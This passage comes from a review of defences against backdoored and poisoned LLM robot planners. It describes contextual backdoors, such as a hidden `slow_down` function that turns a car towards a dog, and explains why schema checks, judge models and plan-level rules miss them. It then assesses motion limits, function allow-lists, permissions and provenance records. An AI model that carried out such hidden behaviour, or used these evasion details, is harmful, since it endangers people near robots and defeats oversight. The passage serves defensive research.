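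The Wuhan group's survey of robot security lists this as an output-schema defence, which is misleading. A schema check tests whether a command has the right fields and types of values. The malicious left turns were valid JSON and would have passed. The second model caught them because they didn't match the user's request. The mismatch was obvious because the researchers counted an attack only when the user had asked for something other than a left turn.

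The equivalent schema check for a code-writing planner would confirm that a program calls only functions that exist, with sensible arguments, and `slow_down` would pass. It would also pass a meaning check on the program, because its name matches the word "slowly". To detect the attack, the second model would have to check the low-level commands that the function issues while it runs, such as turning towards a dog and accelerating. Nobody has tested this, and an eight-second check would be far too slow, since even at 1 km/h the car would travel more than two metres before the check finished. The delay from a single check before the program starts would be tolerable for a household errand, but that check would cover only the part of the program that looks harmless.

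### Rules about what a robot may do

Runtime rules use fixed conditions in place of the judge. Huang and colleagues explain that these conditions need to account for the robot's surroundings, because "move forward" is safe in an open space but disastrous beside a cliff.

The Wuhan survey covers 61 defences, and 46 protect the commands that pass from the model to the robot. Only two protect the material a model reads, such as examples, memory and retrieved documents, and neither targets poisoned examples. One protects mobile robots against malicious instructions slipped into their input, and the other keeps the robots in a team from contaminating one another's prompts.

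The survey does not give effect sizes, so it cannot show which defence works best, but it does record where each was tested. Four of the rule-based systems for robots that plan with language models had tests both in simulation and on a real robot:

- **Safety Chip** translates safety requirements from ordinary language into temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events, and removes planned actions that would break them.
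- **RoboGuard** adapts general safety rules to the robot's current situation and uses them to produce safe controls.
- **SafeGate** writes a safety contract for each task and uses a logic solver to check the plan against it before the robot moves.
- **RoboSafe** expresses its rules as executable code and applies them during planning and while the robot acts.

The survey does not list poisoned context among the threats that any of the four covers.

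Whether such a rule would stop a contextual backdoor depends on where the system enforces it. A rule applied to the plan would miss the backdoor, because the plan sits above the implanted function and "slow down, then stop at the bus" breaks no sensible rule. A trial run beforehand would also miss it unless someone had put a dog in the scene, because the movement would otherwise look normal. A rule applied to motor commands sits below the function, so it covers any command the hidden code issues.

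A simple rule of this second kind ties a vehicle's speed to the free distance ahead:

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ is the delay before the brakes act, $a$ is the braking deceleration and $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the direction of travel. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the speed limit is 33 km/h when the obstacle is 10 metres away, 13 km/h at 2 metres and 5 km/h at half a metre. If the hidden function turns the car towards a dog and commands full speed, the controller overrides the command, and the car slows to a halt as the gap closes. The rule needs a distance sensor, but it doesn't have to recognise dogs, process language or detect triggers. It should work equally well against a weight-level backdoor or a programming mistake.

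This kind of rule still has reliable information during the attack, because the dog really is there and the sensors are working. The Wuhan group warn that a rule can fail when an attacker forges the facts it relies on, but the contextual backdoor does not forge them.

Rules about motion don't restrict its purpose, though. A robot arm that must touch objects cannot keep its distance from them, and an arm that gently picks up the wrong tomato stays within any limit on speed or force. The household robot that threw away a phone also moved normally. Stopping it would take a rule such as "never put electronics in the bin", which somebody would have to think of in advance. The Wuhan group identify this as the main bottleneck for formal rules, since nobody can list every hazard.

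### Controlling which functions can run

Without the implanted function, a compromised program calls a function that does not exist. The function library is therefore the most promising place to stop the attack, although this is inferred from how the attack works and nobody has tested it.

The robot can compute a fingerprint of each function's code and refuse to run any function whose fingerprint is not on an allow-list of approved functions. A digital signature proves who released the code and that nobody has changed it since. Either check would block an outsider who slips `slow_down` into an update, and would also catch a change to an existing function, such as the altered `SELECT` in the biased-content attack. The planner should check the whole program against the list before the robot starts, because halting at an unapproved call partway through could leave a car standing in the road.

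This only moves the decision to whoever approves the code. A signature on a poisoned package proves that the publisher released it, but not what it does. Someone still has to read the function, and the five developers in the inspection test missed about a third of the programs even though they could see all the code.

Restricting permissions would help when whoever reviews the code misses the backdoor. A function that slows a car needs to set the speed, but it doesn't need the camera or the steering. If `slow_down` can only set the speed, no code inside it can look for a dog or turn the car. Similarly, `enter` should be able to move the household robot but not its gripper. The Wuhan group recommend limiting each robot skill to the privileges it needs and bounding the values it may send. Ordinary Python does not enforce such limits between functions in one program, so the developer would have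 to run them in separate processes and pass their requests through a gatekeeper.

Permissions offer less protection when a function needs dangerous access to do its job. VoxPoser's `generate_map` has to use the camera and steer the arm, so an altered version would need no extra permissions.

The table applies these controls to the five attack modes. Apart from the driving monitor's result on crashes, every entry is inference.

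| Attack mode | Control most likely to stop it | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious behaviour | Limits on speed and distance, enforced below the function | Harm done with normal movements, such as binning a phone |
| Loss of availability | A cap on each function's computing time | Functions that legitimately generate images |
| Shutdown | Letting only a separate safety controller disable the motors | An attacker who also controls that controller |
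| Biased content | Reviewing the function and testing it on varied pictures | Bias that shows only in pictures nobody tested |
| Privacy extraction | Blocking network connections to unapproved addresses | A robot that normally sends its images to an approved server the attacker can read |

### Recording where the examples came from

The prompt defences that failed all relied on the content of the examples. Poisoned demonstrations are hard to detect this way because each one pairs a reasonable instruction with a reasonable program. Provenance records add information that the text does not contain, namely who supplied each example and when. The Wuhan group propose labelling every piece of information with its source, a timestamp, evidence that nobody has altered it, and a statement of what it may influence. For stored memories, they also propose quarantine before use, expiry dates and a way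 to undo poisoning.

In a planner, this would let a developer keep unreviewed examples out of the prompt. A weaker policy would cap how many examples from one outside source can appear together. The cap should work well against crude poisoning, since Sun and colleagues found that a model almost never copied an unwanted line that appeared in only one of four examples. It would be less reliable against optimised examples, which stayed mostly effective when diluted in the clean-example test.

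The record must also cover the programs that the model writes. If a planner saves a program and later reuses it as an example, the saved copy should list the sources of the demonstrations that were in the prompt when the model wrote it. A developer who discovers a poisoned package could then find every program written with its demonstrations in the prompt, including programs for requests with no trigger word.

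Checking where the examples came from would do little against a harmful function that is already installed, since a model may call `slow_down` just because of its name. Such checks matter more for attacks like BadCodePrompt, where the harmful lines are in the program itself and a list of approved functions would not catch them.

### Who holds the control

Each of these measures depends on an honest party operating it. A developer who assembles a planner from public packages can check the source of the examples, approve the functions and set the motion limits. When the provider is the attacker, as in the scenario of Obidov and colleagues, it can label its own examples as trusted and sign its own functions. The customer can then rely only on protections outside the provider's control.

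A robot that takes its commands from an online service can be partly protected by limits that its manufacturer builds in or its owner sets, such as a speed cap in the motor controller, an emergency stop with its own sensor, and a firewall on the local network. These limits do not depend on the provider's honesty, though a dishonest provider could still do harm within them. A provider who also supplies the robot's software should not be able to change them through an ordinary update.

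The Wuhan group suggest running simple geometric checks on every movement, with a language model reviewing the robot's behaviour less often and stepping in when something looks unusual. This division also makes sense for speed, because the geometric check can run many times a second on a small processor, while the second model in the robot experiment needed several seconds to judge a single command.
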